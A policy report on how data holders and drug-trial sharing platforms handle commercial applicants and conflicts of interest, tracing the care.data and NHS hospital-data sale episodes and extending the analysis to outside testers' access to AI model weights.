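# Commercial applicants and conflicts of interest in access to research data and AI model weights

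## How data holders decide who gets access, and where conflicts of interest arise

Hospitals, statistics agencies and medical research projects hold detailed records about millions of people, and outside researchers want to use them. A data holder is the body that controls such records and grants or refuses access to them. It mostly offers de-identified data, which are records about individual people with names and other direct identifiers removed, although someone with enough outside information may still work out whom a record describes. Many applicants come from universities, while others work for drug companies, insurers, technology firms or consultancies. Companies that apply usually expect to make money from the data or the results, and data holders in Britain have argued for more than a decade over when that expectation should count against an applicant. The question now also arises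 for the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns during training.

### One application from start to finish

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, where outside researchers analyse unpublished government records. The service had 868 active projects in July 2026. Suppose a statistician at a consultancy wants to use it to study school records.

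The statistician first needs personal accreditation. ONS checks for either three years of quantitative research experience or a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics. The applicant then takes a course on handling data safely, passes a test and accepts a confidentiality declaration. Their name normally goes on a public register. Identity matters more where applicants come from all over the world, as they do at UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), written after a data breach that April, describes background checks on every researcher and a search of sanctions lists for each person and institution.

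Even after accreditation, the statistician needs approval for each project before seeing any records. The statistician sets out the project's aims, methods and required data. According to ONS, reviewers check that the plan is complete and feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, and the department that supplied the records may have to agree. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project on behalf of a Research Accreditation Panel, which reviews riskier proposals itself. The panel is an access committee, a group that decides on applications for the data holder. In the year to September 2026, the median time to approve an application was 50 working days, and the median wait for data after that was another 17.

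A contract usually comes next. At UK Biobank, every research institution signs a standard, non-negotiable agreement before it receives anything. The institution promises to use the data only for the approved project and not to sell them or pass them on.

The statistician now logs in to a secure environment, a controlled computer system where approved users can analyse data but not take copies away. ONS allows machine learning there but does not let anyone export a trained model file. UK Biobank's committee warned that a user might be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them.

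In the last step, staff check each table or chart for anything that could identify a person before it leaves the system. The Department for Education's *DfE ONS statistical disclosure control policy* sets a default threshold of 10, so a table showing that four pupils in a district share a rare characteristic would normally not be released. The researcher can argue for an exception, which the department can grant. *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*, from ADR UK, a programme that supports research on government records, explains that researchers may keep cleared results indefinitely and share them in line with the project's terms.

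From 2024, UK Biobank's platform blocked direct downloads of participants' records, but researchers could still export their own results files without anyone screening them. In April 2026, sellers advertised de-identified participant data on a Chinese consumer website. In two of the three cases, the hospital's lead researcher told UK Biobank that someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account to get in. The approved applicants in all three cases were hospitals, so a ban on companies would not have prevented the breach.

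### The Five Safes

Many data holders organise these steps with a framework called the Five Safes, which grew out of ONS's 2003 plan for a secure research facility. *Five Safes*, the standard account by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, presents the framework as five questions for the data holder. Is this use of the data appropriate (safe projects)? Can we trust the researchers to use the data properly (safe people)? How easily could someone identify a person from the data (safe data)? Does the facility limit unauthorised use (safe settings)? Could the published results expose anyone (safe outputs)? Each "safe" is a matter of degree, and a data holder can tighten one and relax another. A file that anyone may download depends wholly on thorough anonymisation, whereas a secure facility can keep the records detailed because it controls the projects, people, settings and outputs.

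Of the Five Safes, a company's status bears mainly on safe people and safe projects. It makes little difference to safe data, settings or outputs, because the records are just as identifiable, and a count of four just as revealing, whoever is asking. Desai and colleagues include users' incentives under safe people, and a firm that prices insurance has incentives that a university department lacks. Under safe projects, the data holder weighs purpose and public benefit. Desai and colleagues admit a grey area here, where commercial exploitation may be acceptable if the public gains overall. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, would put this judgement before the other four. In their view, it determines whether anyone should use the data at all, and the others are ways of carrying out that decision.

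That relies heavily on a document the applicant writes. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, object that a data holder can judge a project only as well as it can judge the people who describe it. They compare the Five Safes framework to a house of cards, in which a mistake about people brings down the other safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, reply that these critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard, which the framework's designers never intended. They are right about the word, but this does not answer the objection that judging the project depends on judging the people, and Green and Ritchie themselves insist that the five dimensions are not independent. This dependence is awkward with commercial applicants, because they describe their own projects and have a reason to describe them generously.

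### Three kinds of rule

An applicant rule, such as "no insurers", admits or excludes applicants based on who they are. It is easy to apply and to explain to the public. It is also crude, because it shuts out an insurer's epidemiologist who wants to study the causes of stroke along with a colleague who wants to set premiums. Rules that favour respectable applicants have the same weakness. Desai and colleagues call the habit of judging trustworthiness by job title and publications the "myth of the good professor". They found no hard evidence for such criteria, and data professionals they had spoken to thought that seniority, if anything, went with worse behaviour. An excluded company may also get around the rule. Culnane and colleagues describe a firm with no access of its own that works with approved researchers, who run analyses for it or link the data to the firm's.

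Under a purpose rule, access depends instead on what the applicant will do with the data. UK Biobank's current test, which is roughly "health research in the public interest", is one example. This kind of rule treats the insurer's epidemiologist more fairly, but a skilled applicant can satisfy it on paper. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new accreditation criteria that closed in October 2026, proposes that a project's primary purpose must serve the public interest in at least one of six ways, one of which is providing evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the economy. Many commercial projects could fit that description, and a "primary" purpose leaves room for a profitable secondary one. It is even harder to see how researchers use the data after approval. UK Biobank's committee acknowledged that some had used data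 for purposes other than the approved one, including purposes outside health research. UK Biobank compares publications and patents with the original application, but that catches only work that someone makes public.

A condition of access is a duty on an approved applicant, such as publishing the results, keeping certain staff apart or deleting the data when the project ends. Conditions let a data holder approve a doubtful applicant while limiting the damage, but they are hard to enforce. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted the UK Biobank data they had downloaded, although their contracts still required it. ADR UK's *A shared approach to tracking research impact* notes that many researchers also neglect the milder duty to tell ONS what they have published. Threats of prosecution do little to help. Desai and colleagues knew of no national statistics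 agency that had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data, and they report that users take the loss of access or funding far more seriously.

A condition that the computer system enforces is more reliable than one that depends on a promise. But Culnane and colleagues point out that a determined user of a remote secure environment could still photograph or record the screen.

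### Three conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone's financial or other stake could distort how they use the data, what they report, or whom they give access to. In disputes over commercial access, the term covers several different problems, and a rule that addresses one may not address another.

Sometimes an applicant gains from using data in a way that harms the people or firm it came from. An insurer, for example, might analyse health records to find which customers to charge more. Transparency requirements do little to prevent this, because the harm comes from how the insurer uses the analysis, even if the analysis is accurate, published and reviewed by experts. The data holder has to forbid the use or refuse applicants who are likely to attempt it.

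A drug company that studies the safety of its own product stands to gain from a particular finding, so it may choose favourable methods or withhold an unwelcome result. Excluding the company would lose research that patients may welcome, so publication and a chance for others to repeat the analysis are more natural remedies. The Authority's draft criteria would require researchers to make outcomes openly available within a reasonable time. If the Authority agreed to leave details out, it would have to publish the reason.

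The data holder can also have a stake. Access brings in fees, and companies sometimes pay to create the data. Four companies helped fund the sequencing of all 500,000 UK Biobank participants' genomes and were the first users of UK Biobank's analysis platform in late 2020. Other researchers followed in September 2021. Such arrangements may be a sensible way to pay for expensive science, but they give the data holder a reason to keep its funders satisfied.

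Data holders can also benefit from refusing access. Desai and colleagues list research with findings critical of the data owner among the hard cases under safe projects. They also cite Ritchie and Welpton's argument that public bodies rarely count what society loses when they turn down valid work. Correcting a data holder's own bias takes outside decision-makers or criteria that protect critics, because scrutiny of applicants doesn't address it. The Authority's draft gives critics some protection by counting challenges to official statistics as research in the public interest, but the Authority would hear appeals against its own refusals.

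### Model weights and levels of access

AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train advanced AI models. They train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it, including by training away its safeguards. Ordinary customers send queries to the developer's servers and get answers back, without access to the weights.

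Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access into three levels. Black-box access lets a tester query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but not see its internals. Grey-box access adds partial information about the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let the tester train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access lets the tester inspect and alter the model's internal states as it runs, and use its gradients, which show how changing each weight would alter the result.

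A developer can give a tester white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. It can provide access through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite the tester on site, which is close to what a secure environment does for health records. "Access to the weights" can therefore mean working on them under supervision or possessing them, and the risks are very different. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a user with white-box access might still reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even the weights.

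Rules written for health data only partly apply to model weights. A researcher who takes out a table of patient records without permission has taken something sensitive, but one who copies the weights has the whole working product, and the developer cannot get it back. The holder of the weights is also a company with sales to protect. Charnock and colleagues list damage to the developer's reputation among the risks of letting testers examine a model closely, so a developer that decides on access to its own model always has a data holder's conflict of interest. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to health-related research in the public interest, by industry as well as universities, and an access committee can check applications against that agreement. Model weights usually have no participants who have given comparable consent, so a rule about permitted purposes has no obvious starting point.

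There is no established procedure for deciding which commercial applicants get access to model weights. Developers often arrange outside testing voluntarily, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Rules for commercial access to weights therefore have to be worked out from the rules for other kinds of data, and three kinds of applicant make this difficult in different ways. A rival AI developer has the expertise to find dangerous flaws in a competitor's model, but could use the same access to copy how the model works. An evaluation firm, which tests other companies' AI models for capabilities, risks or security, may depend on fees from the developer it is judging and may carry knowledge from one client to the next. A consultancy or accounting firm could check a developer's claims much as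 an auditor checks accounts, while other parts of the same firm sell advice to that developer or its competitors.

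## care.data and the sale of hospital records to actuaries, 2012 to 2016

In England, the argument about companies' access to health data peaked over care.data, a plan to copy records from family doctors' practices into a national database. NHS England, the body in charge of the health service, paused the plan in February 2014. Within days, the public learned that another NHS body had sold hospital records to actuaries two years earlier. Parliament then limited the purposes for which the data holder could release such records, but this did not save care.data, which the government abandoned in July 2016.

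### What care.data would have collected

England already had a national collection of hospital records, the Hospital Episode Statistics, but it did not cover care outside hospitals, which *Understanding the care.data conundrum* (Vezyridis and Timmons, 2017) puts at 90% of the total. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which had taken over the national health data in April 2013, was to fill this gap with records from general practitioners (GPs). It would have extracted each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender, along with diagnoses, referrals, prescriptions, vaccinations, test results and family history.

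HSCIC needed the identifying details to match a patient's GP records with their hospital records. It planned to replace them with a code before passing the records on, a step known as pseudonymisation. Universities could apply for the data, and so could drug companies and other businesses. Each recipient would sign an agreement not to re-identify patients and to use the data only for the stated purpose.

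The Health and Social Care Act 2012 required GPs to hand over the records. GPs were also legally responsible for using their patients' data fairly, so they had to explain a programme that, according to Vezyridis and Timmons, most of them knew little about.

Patients who objected had to tell their GP, because there was no national form. A "type 1" objection kept a patient's records from leaving the practice. A "type 2" objection stopped HSCIC from passing on information that identified the patient. Neither let patients allow university research while refusing companies.

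### The January assurance and the February disclosure

In January 2014, NHS England's chief data officer, Geraint Lewis, replied to press reports that patient data would be for sale. In *Response to Guardian story*, Lewis promised that nobody would get data "for the purposes of selling or administering any kind of insurance" and said that the NHS never profited from providing data to outsiders.

In late February the Telegraph reported that an insurance society had obtained 13 years of hospital data on 47 million patients. The newspaper claimed that the society had followed patients' medical histories by date of birth and postcode, and that its work had led to a recommendation to raise prices for thousands of customers. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2014) reproduced the opening of the story in *UK*.

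The buyer was the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a non-profit professional body whose members estimate risks for insurers and pension funds. A working party of its volunteers asked the NHS Information Centre, HSCIC's predecessor, for the data in 2011. According to Cover's *IFoA paid for medical records to compile pricing report*, the institute paid £2,220 in January 2012, which works out at about a penny for every 200 patients. Boiten (2014), in *Time for some truth about who is feeding off our NHS data*, put the price at around £20,000 but gave no source. Cover's figure, which came from the BBC, is more credible.

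The working party received about 188 million records of admissions to NHS hospitals in England between April 1997 and March 2010, according to *Extending the Critical Path* (Banthorpe, Cleverley and colleagues, 2013). The records contained 47.5 million different patient codes, the source of the "47 million patients" reported in the press. The number of patients was probably a little lower, because some had more than one code.

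Slides that Banthorpe, Cleverley and colleagues (2014) presented under the same title in February 2014 list the fields in each record. A record included the patient's age and gender, when the episode of care began and ended, how the patient was admitted, and up to 20 diagnoses and 20 operations. It also gave the patient's postal district and a much smaller census area, typically of about 1,500 people. Other fields gave the area's deprivation rank and the neighbourhood types that two marketing data companies, CACI and Experian, assign to postcodes.

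The actuaries wanted these records to help price critical illness insurance, which pays out when a customer develops a listed condition such as cancer or a heart attack. Insurers need to know how often people of each age get such a condition for the first time. Earlier working parties had only summary counts, so they had to estimate how many were repeat cases. This working party could use the patient codes to count first cases directly.

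The actuaries used the data up to 2006 to establish each patient's medical history, then counted new cases from 2007 to 2009. If a patient had a heart attack in 2005 and cancer in 2008, for example, the cancer did not count as a first critical illness. They then added estimates of sudden deaths outside hospital and divided by the number of people at risk. For men aged 40 to 59, this gave about 30 new cancer cases per 10,000 a year.

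The working party produced a table of rates for 36 conditions, by age and sex, which insurers could compare with their own figures. It also found that the type of neighbourhood strongly predicted heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure, which were more common in poorer areas, while melanoma was more common in richer ones. It concluded that "the use of geodemographic profiling could refine Critical illness pricing bases."

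### What the press exaggerated and what officials got wrong

The Telegraph correctly reported the years covered and the link to insurance prices, but it got the identifying details wrong. The slides list age and postal district, and HSCIC stated that its predecessor had not supplied full postcodes or dates of birth. Adding the neighbourhood types required full postcodes, but Boiten reports that the data holder did this before the sale.

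The claim about premiums was also too strong. HSCIC said the actuaries had studied general differences in critical illness, and their method supports this, since it produced rates for whole age groups and did not price individuals. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2014) denied recommending any change in insurance pricing, and the summary of the working party's paper contains no such recommendation.

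The institute's other denials are less convincing. It objected to the phrase "sold to insurers" and said it had not given the source data to its members or to other organisations. But seven of the eleven authors worked for reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, and two for insurers. The institute also called the research a reference point "rather than a tool used to set pricing", but Banthorpe and colleagues wrote that they intended it for all actuaries involved in pricing this kind of cover.

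Ministers and officials also made mistakes. On 27 February 2014 Jane Ellison, a health minister, told MPs that the actuaries' data had been "publicly available, non-identifiable and in aggregate form". She apologised four days later, as Hansard's *Points of Order* (2014) records. In fact, the institute had asked for pseudonymised records of individual patients and had promised to publish only anonymous results. Ellison added that the NHS Information Centre had not treated the request as one for sensitive information.

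In a statement carried by the Gulf Times, HSCIC said that the hospital data it now supplied was "completely protected" and did not identify individuals. That was too confident for the kind of data the actuaries had. Someone who knew a neighbour's approximate age and the date they went into hospital might well find the neighbour's record among the records for the same small area, and then read about every other admission since 1997. Boiten thought the actuaries could have re-identified many patients if they had wanted to, though there is no sign that they tried.

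*Lack of ‘scrutiny’ allowed patient data to be sold to insurers* (National Health Executive, 2014) reports that the Department of Health defended itself by saying the rules had changed in 2013 and would no longer permit such a sale. But when the campaign group medConfidential asked HSCIC which recipients sold insurance, HSCIC could not say, because its application process did not include the question. Without that information, HSCIC could not have enforced a ban on insurers and would have had trouble spotting an insurance purpose that an applicant did not disclose.

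Lewis's January assurance was not strictly false, because it concerned a new programme. *Patients' hospital data sold to insurers* (National Health Executive, 2014) pointed out that the actuaries had bought older hospital data, to which separate rules applied. But few patients could have been expected to know this. HSCIC managed both collections, care.data was essentially the hospital database with GP records added, and the same system had allowed the sale without public scrutiny.

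### The Partridge review

On 25 February 2014, MPs on the Health Committee questioned HSCIC about past data releases and were not satisfied with the answers. HSCIC's board then asked Nick Partridge, one of its non-executive directors, to review every release by the NHS Information Centre between April 2005 and March 2013. Partridge was therefore examining the predecessor of an organisation he helped to oversee, which had kept many of the predecessor's staff. The accounting firm PwC did the detailed work in six weeks.

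PwC first listed the 3,059 releases that carried some risk of identifying people. *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) broke them down by recipient. Universities had received 879, the Department of Health and the wider NHS 827, and private companies 588, about a fifth of the total. In two cases nobody could establish who had received the data.

PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014) describes testing roughly a tenth of the releases for the right approvals and agreements. The auditors chose the sample "haphazardly", an auditing term for without a formal random method, so the results cannot support precise estimates for the whole list. Of 118 tested releases that needed a committee's approval, 109 had evidence of it.

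The other nine were all releases of hospital data. Seven dated from 2005 to 2009, when a contractor called Northgate ran the release service, and PwC could not confirm approval for any of the seven it tested from that period. PwC also ranked Northgate among the private companies that received the most data. The ranking gives no dates, so Northgate may not have handled its own requests, but a data holder that lets a contractor manage access should separately supervise the contractor's own applications. Partridge concluded that the NHS Information Centre should have managed the contract more tightly.

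The ranking shows how varied "commercial users" were. The largest recipient was CHKS, a healthcare data company, with 45 releases. The consultancy McKinsey had 17, and the drug companies AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline had 16 and 11. Binleys, which sold healthcare data and mailing lists, had 12. No insurer was among the top 20.

Reinsurers, which sell cover to insurers, had nevertheless obtained data directly. Partridge found four agreements that allowed three reinsurers to go on using hospital data until 2015 and 2016. The Guardian gave details in *NHS patient data audit uncovers 'significant lapses' in confidentiality*. Scor and a British subsidiary of the Reinsurance Group of America had each received about a decade of records, including partial postcodes and patients' month and year of birth, and had used them to set reinsurance premiums for critical illness cover. The third company had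 two years of data, including NHS numbers, and used it in a product it sold.

These agreements are more troubling than the actuaries' purchase because the reinsurers used patient records for their own pricing, whereas the actuaries published their results for anyone to read. In February, HSCIC accurately stated that the actuaries had not analysed individual premiums, but it did not mention the other deals. Partridge had HSCIC's chief executive write to the three companies asking them to delete the data.

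A rule against commercial applicants would also have failed to prevent some of the clearest breaches, which did not involve companies. PwC found nine long-running medical studies that were receiving data on deaths without the legal approval they needed. All nine were at universities, a hospital trust or medical research institutes, and they included work on breast cancer and childhood disability. HSCIC suspended their access but did not make them delete the data they already had, because deletion could have destroyed years of useful research.

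PwC saw no "significant or systemic failings", but Partridge wrote that the records were too poor to show whether every release had been for an appropriate purpose. Partridge's conclusion is safer, because PwC did not check how recipients had used the data or whether they had deleted it, and could not be sure that its list was complete. medConfidential's press release *Partridge Review* drew attention to PwC's caveat that it was giving no formal assurance about its findings.

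Partridge also noted that no individual had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality, but this is weak reassurance because most patients did not know that the NHS Information Centre was releasing their records.

Partridge made nine recommendations, which HSCIC began to act on that summer. They included a single process for all requests, a public register listing the purpose of each release, audits of recipients, and a secure environment for outside users. HSCIC's *Progress on the Partridge Review Recommendations* (2014) shows that by August 2014 HSCIC had contacted 542 data recipients whose agreements had ended and asked them to confirm that they had deleted the data.

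### Would the Care Act 2014 have stopped them?

While Partridge was at work, the government added a purpose rule to a bill already before Parliament. Section 122 of the Care Act 2014 allowed HSCIC to use its general power to release data only if it considered that the purpose was either to provide care (health care or social care for adults) or to promote health. HSCIC also had to take account of advice from an independent committee.

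According to the official explanatory notes, *Section 122*, the rule permits uses such as research on patterns of disease for the early stages of developing a treatment, but not release for "solely commercial purposes such as for commercial insurance".

The HSCIC board paper *Care Bill Amendments* stated that some points remained unclear, including which types of information the rule covered and whether it limited the countries that could receive data. In a briefing on the *Care Bill*, medConfidential (2014) argued that the amendments did not address the fundamental concerns about the lack of control over releases. The rule can be tested against the recipients that Partridge and PwC identified.

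An application to build a pricing benchmark for critical illness insurance should fail, because it is almost exactly the example in the explanatory notes. But the same study could be described as research into how often people develop serious illnesses and how this varies with deprivation, which sounds much more like promoting health. The actuaries' institute said in February 2014 that the NHS data was available to organisations "looking to further critical illness research".

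The institute's later plans show how such an application might look. Its undated *Terms of reference critical illness incident rates working party* considers another study using hospital data, and suggests keeping the main report focused on "population insights" and perhaps producing separate output for actuaries. The health findings may be valuable, and it is not dishonest to write for two audiences. An access committee would have to decide whether the study was "solely commercial", and on a plain reading a study that included a public health report would not be.

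The reinsurers are an easier case, because setting their own premiums serves neither permitted purpose. The rule would have blocked a new release to them, but it did not recall data they already held, so HSCIC had to ask them to delete it.

A drug company such as AstraZeneca or GlaxoSmithKline could still get data to study how a disease develops or which patients lack a good treatment. The company expects to profit, but the rule allows these purposes. A request for data to decide where sales representatives should concentrate their visits ought to fail. Much work falls between these cases and is hard to classify. A company that studies why hospitals are slow to adopt its new drug may improve both patients' treatment and its own sales, and the Act does not specify how much weight HSCIC should give each.

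A data broker that buys hospital records, analyses them and sells the resulting comparisons to hospitals can say that it supports the provision of care. Many NHS managers rely on these comparisons. A problem arises when the broker sells a similar product to a drug company or an insurer, because the Act makes HSCIC judge the purpose of the release, and the broker makes its sales afterwards. Unless the contract restricts resale and HSCIC checks that the broker complies, data released for a good purpose can be used for a different one.

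The amendment would probably have stopped the actuaries' original project and kept out the reinsurers, provided that both described their aims candidly. It would have allowed most drug company research and given many data brokers access. Ministers intended this because they wanted to keep access for companies that develop treatments while excluding insurance.

Parliament has since loosened the wording. The *Health and Social Care Act 2012*, as amended up to February 2026, applies the rule to NHS England and allows release for "purposes connected with" care or the promotion of health. A broker serving hospitals fits this wording better than it fit the original. Insurance pricing still seems a poor fit, although an applicant would have a slightly stronger argument than before.

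### Why care.data failed

Ministers hoped to save care.data by starting again on a smaller scale. They chose a few areas of England for a trial in late 2014, but worries about confidentiality repeatedly delayed it, and the government closed the programme in July 2016. People who followed the programme closely have offered four main explanations for its failure.

NHS England and the Department of Health blamed poor communication, and communication was indeed poor. NHS England sent one leaflet to each household, and millions of people said they never got theirs. It put a video on YouTube and its own website but ran no national television campaign. According to The Conversation's *NHS has a huge responsibility to protect*, NHS England sent the leaflet only after an order from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Vezyridis and Timmons write that the leaflet focused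 on the benefits and gave little information about opting out, and that the programme's own oversight panel had not properly checked it.

This explanation fits the first pause well. NHS England announced the delay days before the Telegraph published its story about the actuaries, so the story cannot have caused it. But officials then had more than two years to explain the programme better, and the programme still failed. A more honest leaflet would also have had to say that companies could apply for the data, and some patients would have objected to that.

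A second explanation is the weak opt-out. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, wanted HSCIC to take only the records of patients who had agreed. NHS England kept the opt-out but had not prepared for many people to use it. About 1.5 million objections came in, and the system could not start acting on them for more than a year. The delay is strong evidence of a broken promise to the people most worried about their data, but weaker evidence of what had worried them.

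Others pointed to security risks. A single database holding most of the population's medical history would be an attractive target for attackers, and Vezyridis and Timmons note that the NHS reported more data breaches to the regulator than any other organisation. Boiten also cited the discovery that PA Consulting had put hospital data on Google's servers. These concerns were reasonable, but they also applied to other large collections of health data, which continued.

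Vezyridis and Timmons emphasise commercial use and see care.data as part of a policy of turning NHS records into an economic asset. The government had been open about wanting closer ties with business. According to *Care.data and access to UK health records*, the prime minister, David Cameron, said in 2011 that the aim was for the NHS to work "hand-in-glove with industry". HSCIC's chair told MPs that successive governments had pressed for as much data as possible to be available to as many people as possible. Together with the tiny price the actuaries paid, this suggests that pressure to share data mattered more than income from selling it.

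Vezyridis and Timmons' best evidence that commercial use contributed to the opposition to care.data is a comparison with QResearch, ResearchOne and the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which also gathered GP records for research. They describe these as academic and non-profit, and found that the schemes had met far less opposition. If people had simply disliked research on their GP records, those schemes should have met similar opposition. However, care.data was also much larger, and the law required GPs to take part, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of commercial use.

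Commercial use probably did the most lasting damage, partly because of how the opt-out worked. Patients who were happy to support medical research but did not want insurers to benefit could only be sure of this by keeping their records out of care.data altogether, so university researchers lost those records too. A clearer leaflet or a more secure database would not have solved this problem.

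## How drug companies opened trial data to outsiders, including rivals, from 2011

A public body decided on companies' applications for NHS records, but the company that pays for a drug trial, called the sponsor, usually holds the trial's records. An applicant for those records may work for a firm that sells a competing drug. Trial data is therefore the closest parallel in health research to AI model weights, which a developer might be asked to show to a competitor.

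### Why sponsors began to share

A clinical study report is the sponsor's account of a trial, including its methods, results and statistics. Patient-level data are the records of each participant. A reader can look for gaps in a report, but needs the patient-level data to repeat the analysis or study a question the sponsor did not address.

According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 as an idea for addressing problems in clinical trial research. Two Yale professors founded it in 2013, and Johnson & Johnson joined the following year. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) opened its own site for data requests, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), in May 2013. Wellcome's *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed* reports that 13 other companies joined CSDR within two years.

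Drug companies were under pressure to show that their drugs were safe and effective. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) explains that the industry wrote principles for sharing data in response to calls for transparency, and that Johnson & Johnson then looked for an independent organisation to act as an intermediary between it and applicants. This made sense because few critics would trust a sponsor that chose who could check its work.

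However, Kao (2022) found in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose trial results, because they wanted to stop rivals learning from them. Rivals could learn much more from patient-level data.

### Who decides, and on what terms

Johnson & Johnson's drug business, Janssen, announced that Yale University's YODA project would make the final decision on every request for its trial data, and said no company had done this before. Yale School of Public Health's guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, updated in January 2026, sets out the current rules. YODA asks whether a proposal has a clear scientific purpose and would add to general medical knowledge. Johnson & Johnson reports whether anyone is already doing similar work, but an overlap does not rule a request out. The company has more influence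 over trials not yet on the platform, because it assesses whether it can legally and practically prepare the data.

YODA checks the purpose of commercial applicants' projects and refuses those with "non-scientific purposes, such as litigation or commercial interests". The lead researcher must also belong to an institution that can oversee research, and YODA's guide gives universities, healthcare organisations and government agencies as examples. Drug companies are not among these examples, but the guide does not exclude them. The lead researcher and key colleagues each complete a conflict of interest form, and YODA posts the request, a summary of the sponsor's assessment and the decision online.

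At CSDR, sponsors can still block requests. A secretariat first checks that the application is complete and that the team includes a statistician and plans to publish. The sponsor then reviews the proposal and, according to CSDR's *Review of Requests*, may turn down a study that competes with its own publication plans. The *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) says that some sponsors may also, "in exceptional circumstances", veto a request because of a potential conflict of interest or a competitive risk. They must do so before the independent panel reviews the request, and CSDR publishes their justification.

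The panel, which has a chair and three members, then judges the science, the publication plan and any conflicts of interest that could affect the research. The sponsor cannot overturn the panel's decision, and the applicant cannot appeal it. Neither document bans commercial use or litigation outright, although individual sponsors have their own policies.

At Vivli, a non-profit platform based in Massachusetts, the company that contributed the data also sees each proposal before the panel does, under the *IRP Charter* (2025). Companies can choose whether to use the panel at all, according to Vivli's *Independent Review Panel*. Vivli's *IRP Charter* (2020) gave some companies the same veto as at CSDR. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial*, a list that runs to April 2026, still includes competitive risk as a ground for refusal. It also includes having a "commercial or litigious" aim.

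Several terms in Vivli's standard contract would matter a great deal to a rival. Recipients may carry out only the analysis in their approved plan, and Vivli publishes their funding sources and potential conflicts of interest (Vivli, 2025). Recipients must hand over any paper at least 30 days before they submit it to a journal, so the sponsor can comment and have its confidential information removed. They own whatever they invent, but the sponsor gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention with its own data and drugs. The sponsor also has 180 days to open negotiations for an exclusive licence.

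Under its Policy 0070, the European Union's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to market a drug (EMA, 2019). Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and the companies do not choose the readers. In 2014, after people it consulted objected to on-screen reading alone, EMA added downloads for academic and other non-commercial research only. Users who download must prove their identity and give an address in the EU. They do not have to declare conflicts of interest, and nobody reviews their research plans.

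EMA's terms forbid anyone to use the reports to support an application to market a drug anywhere in the world. They also forbid "any unfair commercial use", which the policy does not define, and they do not mention litigation. But EMA also wants a "level playing field" on which all drug developers, including rivals, can learn from past successes and failures. A company that reads about a failed trial and drops a similar project has arguably made commercial use of the report, but that use is hardly unfair.

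Sponsors can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to black out commercially confidential passages, such as details of laboratory tests or exploratory measurements that hint at a drug's next use. EMA makes the decision, and it considers most of a report not confidential. EMA suspended publication for a time for all but COVID-19 medicines, according to its *Clinical data publication*. It has resumed publication for drugs with new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards. EMA left patient-level data to a later phase of the policy and still publishes only reports.

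### A rival's request at YODA and at Vivli

Suppose a company is developing a drug for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. It wants to know how long patients take to respond to existing drugs so it can decide how long its trial should run. It asks for patient-level data from Johnson & Johnson through YODA, and from a second manufacturer that shares data through Vivli and has kept the right to veto requests.

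If the company says it wants to plan its own trial, both requests will probably fail. YODA would see a commercial interest, and the second manufacturer could refuse on the grounds that the aim is commercial. GSK gave that reason on Vivli when it refused safety data to someone who hoped to "speed up clinical development of novel gout therapy".

The company might instead propose a publishable study of patients who respond slowly, led by a doctor at a university. YODA would then judge the science and read the conflict of interest forms. Johnson & Johnson could mention similar research but could not block the request. The request would have a reasonable chance of approval unless YODA decided that its real purpose was commercial. At Vivli, the second manufacturer could veto the same proposal before the independent panel considered it. AbbVie used this veto to refuse a study of its own drug, entitled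 "Delayed Clinical Response to Adalimumab in Patients with Crohn's Disease".

Even if the second manufacturer approved, the applicant might withdraw, because few drug developers would want to give a competitor free rights to their inventions. YODA's contracts vary by sponsor, so its terms could be easier or harder to accept.

The company could also read any reports EMA has published on the two drugs, without asking either manufacturer, but it could not use them to run its own analysis of individual patients' data. None of these routes has a procedure for showing the data only to a rival's outside experts, which courts sometimes allow for trade secrets.

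### What the published counts show

The newest totals for the three request platforms come from different dates. YODA's are in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with Joseph Ross of YODA and Karla Childers of Johnson & Johnson. CSDR's come from its *Metrics* page, and Vivli's come from Vivli.

| Platform | Date | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or lapsed |
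|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA | 1 January 2025 | not given | 431 | not given | not given |
| CSDR | 1 April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 117 | 151 |
| Vivli | 1 October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 281 | 865 |

CSDR's refusals include proposals that the panel sent back with advice to resubmit. CSDR's last column covers only requests that ended before the panel decided. Vivli's categories add up to more than its total, so they must overlap, and an exact approval rate can't be calculated from them.

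Some of the 865 requests withdrawn on Vivli may have been refusals in effect, because a researcher who gets discouraging questions from a sponsor can give up before the sponsor formally refuses. Vivli does not publish the reasons for withdrawals.

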